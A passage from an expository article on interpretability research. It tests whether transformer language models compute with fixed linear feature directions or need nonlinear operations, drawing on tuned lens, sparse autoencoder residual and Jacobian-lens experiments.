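*How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) avoids the problem with the residual connection by fitting linear maps only to what the MLP layers contribute. In BERT, an early transformer that reads a whole text at once, these maps left 30–60% of the variance unexplained. This is better evidence that the layers do something nonlinear, but some of the unexplained variance might not affect accuracy, because later layers might not use it.

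*Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023) describes replacing a softmax attention layer with a linear attention layer trained to imitate it. The approximation improved in every layer except the first as the number of input dimensions increased. Linear attention drops the softmax but still multiplies queries, keys and values together. Doubling every activation therefore multiplies the output by eight, so linear attention is not an affine map, despite its name. A successful replacement would show that a layer doesn't need softmax, but the layer might still need to compare positions.

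A harder test replaces all the remaining layers with one affine map. This map, called the tuned lens, is trained separately for each layer to predict the model's final output from an activation at that layer. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) studied the tuned lens in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. In roughly the first third of the layers, the linear part of the map did almost nothing. The tuned lens's advantage over applying the unembedding directly came from the constant term, which is the same for every input.

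So no single affine map could replace the later layers from that point. However, the map takes input from only one position, while the later layers can also use information from earlier ones, so some of the failure may come from missing inputs rather than missing nonlinear steps.

### A new linear map for every input

A transformer can equal a linear map on each individual text and still be far from linear overall, as the matrix A(x) showed. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) constructs such maps for models with up to 70 billion parameters. It holds the normalisation divisors, the attention weights and the nonlinear factor in each activation function fixed at their values for a given text. The remaining steps are linear, so one matrix per input token reproduces the output.

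The activation function Swish shows what this kind of linearity means. It multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1:

Swish(x) = x · σ(x)

At x = 2, σ(x) is 0.88, so the output xσ(x) is 1.76. If we freeze σ(x) at 0.88, the rule "multiply by 0.88" is exact at x = 2, but at x = −2 it gives −1.76 when the true output is −0.24. The rule is also wrong about small changes. Raising x from 2 to 2.1 increases the true output by 0.11, while the rule predicts 0.09. Multiplying by the derivative at x = 2 would predict that change correctly but would not give the right output at x = 2.

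Both accounts predict that Golden's reconstruction will succeed, because for any nonzero x, f(x) equals f(x)/x times x, however complicated f is. The reconstruction is still useful for describing a single prediction. For "The bridge out of Marin is the", which Llama 3.2 3B continues with "most", the matrices had very low rank, and their main output directions corresponded to candidate next words such as "most" and "one".

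*Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) contains a theorem about transformers with linear attention, where most of the computation lies in choosing which linear map to apply. The output of every layer is a linear function of the input, but its coefficients can depend on the input in complicated, nonlinear ways. The linear form limits the model, which cannot represent a quadratic function, for example. But the changing coefficients let it run powerful learning algorithms on the examples in its prompt.

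The accounts differ in how many inputs they predict one map can cover. If directions with fixed effects were enough, one map should cover all inputs. Each of Golden's matrices covers one text, and each affine map of Hernandez and colleagues covers many subjects but only one relation.

### Blending two inputs

An affine map has to turn a blend of two inputs into the same blend of the two outputs. Gurnee and colleagues ran an experiment that checks this, although they designed it to study how a model settles on one interpretation of an ambiguous input. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of the embeddings of two countries:

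(1 − α) e_B + α e_A

They raised α from 0 to 1 and recorded the activation h(α) at that position in every layer. Its place on the line between the two pure cases is

share = (h(α) − h_B) · (h_A − h_B) / |h_A − h_B|²

where h_A and h_B are the activations for the unmixed countries. If the layers up to that point were affine, the share would equal α. Across 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences, it was roughly proportional to α in the early layers. From about 38% of the way through the model, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply between them at some value of α.

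This result is fairly direct evidence of a nonlinear step, and measuring it doesn't require a trained probe. It is also consistent with linear storage, because once the model has settled on a country, the activation is close to the one for that country alone. The experiment therefore tests how the feature forms, not how the model stores it. But mixed embeddings never occur in ordinary text, so the model may respond less sharply to ordinary ambiguity.

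### Switching two features on and off

We can also test whether the effects of two features add up. Run the model with both features off, with each one on alone, and with both on, and write f₀₀, f₁₀, f₀₁ and f₁₁ for the four outputs. The interaction is

f₁₁ − f₁₀ − f₀₁ + f₀₀

If each feature changes the output by a fixed amount, the interaction is zero. The exclusive-or network for "not bad" gives 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. An attention score that multiplies the two features gives 1.

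The result depends on how we measure the output. Suppose that each feature adds 2 to the log odds of an answer:

| First feature | Second feature | Log odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | −4 | 0.02 |
| On | Off | −2 | 0.12 |
| Off | On | −2 | 0.12 |
| On | On | 0 | 0.50 |

The interaction is zero for the log odds but 0.28 for the probability because the final softmax is nonlinear, so log odds are better for studying the earlier layers. Even with log odds, normalisation causes some interaction between almost any two features, since adding one lengthens the activation and so shrinks the other. Adding random directions of the same length would give a baseline for this effect.

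Someone who favours directions can make the effects add up again by introducing a feature for the combination. In the review example, let x₃ be 1 for "not bad" and 0 otherwise. Then

y = x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃

and all three features have fixed effects. But some layer had to compute x₃ from the other two. The test should therefore change x₁ and x₂ before that layer, where the two accounts still disagree.

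One experiment by Gurnee and colleagues looks like a test of this kind. They replaced a direction for France with one for China in prompts that asked for the country's capital, language or continent. The same replacement often led to the right answer for China. Across 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled its strength.

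Additive effects could produce the same answers without any interaction between the country and the question. Suppose that the replacement raises the logits of "Beijing", "Chinese" and "Asia" by 5, whatever the question. Suppose also that a question about capitals raises the logits of all capitals by 5, and one about languages raises those of all languages by 5. "Beijing" then has the highest logit for the first question and "Chinese" for the second. To tell whether there is an interaction, we would need the logits from all four combinations of country and question, not just the top answers.

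The additive maps that Rohweder and colleagues tested missed many capitals that the model could name correctly, which suggests that adding is often insufficient. But this evidence is indirect, because a badly estimated map could miss a capital even where adding is sufficient.

### What sparse autoencoders fail to rebuild

If an activation is a sparse sum of feature vectors, an autoencoder with a large enough dictionary should be able to rebuild it almost completely. In practice, it always leaves a remainder:

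e = x − x̂

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) tried to predict this remainder from the activation x in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. They fitted a linear map on 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000. In the two Gemma layers they studied most closely, the map explained between 15% and 72% of the remainder's variance, depending on the autoencoder.

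Missing features would make the remainder predictable in this way. Take three feature vectors of length 1 at right angles to each other, and suppose that the dictionary lacks the third. The remainder is then

e = f₃v₃ = (x · v₃) v₃

which is a linear function of x. A larger dictionary could learn v₃ and remove this part.

In middle layers of the two Gemma models, the part of the remainder that the linear map could not predict instead stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew by orders of magnitude, provided that the number of active features did not change. If this continues, larger dictionaries alone will never rebuild the activation completely.

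Engels and colleagues suspect that the nonlinear part of the remainder does not consist of features the autoencoder has yet to learn. A linear map can predict x perfectly from x itself, so whatever it fails to predict in the remainder, x − x̂, must come from x̂. The nonlinear part therefore measures how far the autoencoder's output departs from a linear function of its input, which doesn't make it a measure of the model's nonlinear features.

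Even perfectly linear features can cause such a departure. Suppose an autoencoder ignores a feature when its value is below 0.5 and reconstructs it exactly otherwise. A value of 0.3 leaves a remainder of 0.3, while a value of 0.8 leaves none. The remainder is a nonlinear function of the activation, although the model stores both values along the same direction.

To test whether a poor encoder was the cause, the researchers replaced it with a slower search for the best combination of features from the same dictionary. This reduced the total unexplained variance by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The search had to use the same number of features, however, so it also left out many weak ones. The nonlinear part shrank when they used autoencoders with more active features. Many weak linear features could therefore explain at least some of it.

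The two parts also differed in other ways, but most of these differences were small. New autoencoders trained on each part left 59% of the nonlinear part and 54% of the linear part unexplained, and the features from the nonlinear part were about five percentage points less interpretable. Features from earlier attention and MLP layers explained 4% to 14% of the nonlinear part, which suggests some of it comes from identifiable steps in the computation.

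Later layers use both parts of the autoencoder's error. In Gemma 2 9B, adding either part back to the autoencoder's output recovered some of the lost prediction accuracy, roughly in proportion to the part's size. Those two runs, together with the runs on the autoencoder's output alone and on the original activation, are the four needed to test whether the parts interact. Adding back both parts restores the original activation and all of the lost accuracy, so the two separate shares should add up to 100% if their effects are additive. Engels and colleagues compared each share with the size of its part, which does not test additivity.

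### Choosing directions by their effects on later layers

A probe finds a direction that predicts a label. We could instead choose directions by what they do to the model's output, which connects the description of an activation to the operations that follow it. Gurnee and colleagues do this with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation h would change the activation at the end of the model, at the same position and at later ones. They average the resulting Jacobian matrices over 1,000 texts to get a single matrix J. For a token with the unembedding vector u, the J-lens vector v satisfies

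v · h = u · (J h)

It measures how strongly h would, on average, push the model towards saying that token now or later.

There are more tokens than dimensions, so the J-lens vectors can span the whole activation space. The researchers therefore define the J-space as the set of weighted sums of a few J-lens vectors, usually no more than 25, with nonnegative weights. The J-space part of the activations accounted for at most 10% of their variance. The researchers compare the J-space to the "global workspace" in a neuroscience theory, in which the brain makes a small amount of information available to many processes at once.

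One experiment compared J-lens vectors with probes on questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". Replacing the J-lens vector for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. The experiment also used a probe direction for each intermediate concept, computed by averaging activations from prompts that implied the concept and subtracting the average over all the concepts. Each probe direction was split into its J-space part and the rest, and the two parts were swapped separately on 90 questions.

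| What they swapped | Answers that changed as intended |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors | 60% |
| J-space part of the probe | 61% |
| Rest of the probe | 28% |
| Rest of the probe, with the J-lens readings for the concept held fixed | 6% |

The J-space part contained about 10–15% of the probe's variance but had more than twice the effect of the rest of the probe. The last row suggests that most of the remaining effect also passed through J-lens directions in later layers. A direction's effect on later layers therefore predicts the result of an intervention better than the share of the activation it accounts for. The comparison doesn't show that J-lens vectors work better than the complete probe, because the published text gives no success rate for the complete probe.

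The tuned lens predicted the next token better than the J-lens at every depth. But on multi-step questions, removing J-lens directions affected the output about twice as much as removing tuned-lens directions. So the direction that best predicts an answer is not necessarily the one the model uses to reach it.

The test is partly circular because the researchers chose the J-lens vectors for their effects on the output and then found that they had large effects. But they chose the vector for "spider" because it promotes the word "spider", and swapping it changed the model's answer about the number of legs. Swapping the intermediate concept also took effect earlier in the model than swapping the answer, by a median of about 17% of the model's depth, so it is unlikely that the vector for "spider" simply contained the answer 8.

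The same directions can affect one task and not another. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage with a question or instruction, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space only at the tokens of that question or instruction. The model then named French as the passage's language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Changing the J-lens readings for a line's length changed the length the model reported when asked, but not where it started a new line. The model must therefore use some other representation for line breaks, perhaps the curve that Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

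Removing the ten strongest J-lens directions at each position, over a wide range of layers, reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Gurnee and colleagues say they cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space, so a list of its directions doesn't show when the model uses them. The weights provide part of the explanation, since MLPs in the middle layers amplified J-lens vectors up to about ten times as much as random directions.

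The J-lens covers only concepts with single-token names, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model. The main experiments used Anthropic's own models, but the researchers have published their code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* aims to reproduce a small example on an open model.

### Predictions and results

In the table, "directions suffice" means that a list of stored features, each with a fixed effect, would be enough to predict the output. If a result favours the operations, the model may still store features linearly.

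| Test | Prediction if directions suffice | Prediction if the operations are needed | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace a layer with an affine map | Little loss, even for layers that contribute a lot | Substantial loss, perhaps concentrated on a few tokens | Linear maps can replace a few of the most linear layers with little loss, but they fit BERT's MLP contributions poorly |
| Find a linear map for each input | One map works for many inputs | The map changes with the input | Golden needs new matrices for every text; Hernandez and colleagues need a new map for every relation |
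| Blend two inputs | The activation changes in proportion to the blend | The activation switches from one input to the other | Proportional in early layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, with sharp switches later |
| Switch two features on and off | Zero interaction in the log odds | Interaction clearly above the baseline for random directions | Indirect: additive maps miss facts the model knows, and the top answers after swaps fit both accounts |
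| Enlarge a sparse autoencoder | The remainder shrinks towards zero | Part of the remainder persists | A nonlinear part persists in middle layers, but the autoencoder itself may cause it |
| Swap directions chosen by their later effects | The swap has the same effect in every task that needs the feature | The effect depends on the task | Swaps often change multi-step answers but leave text continuation and line breaks unchanged |
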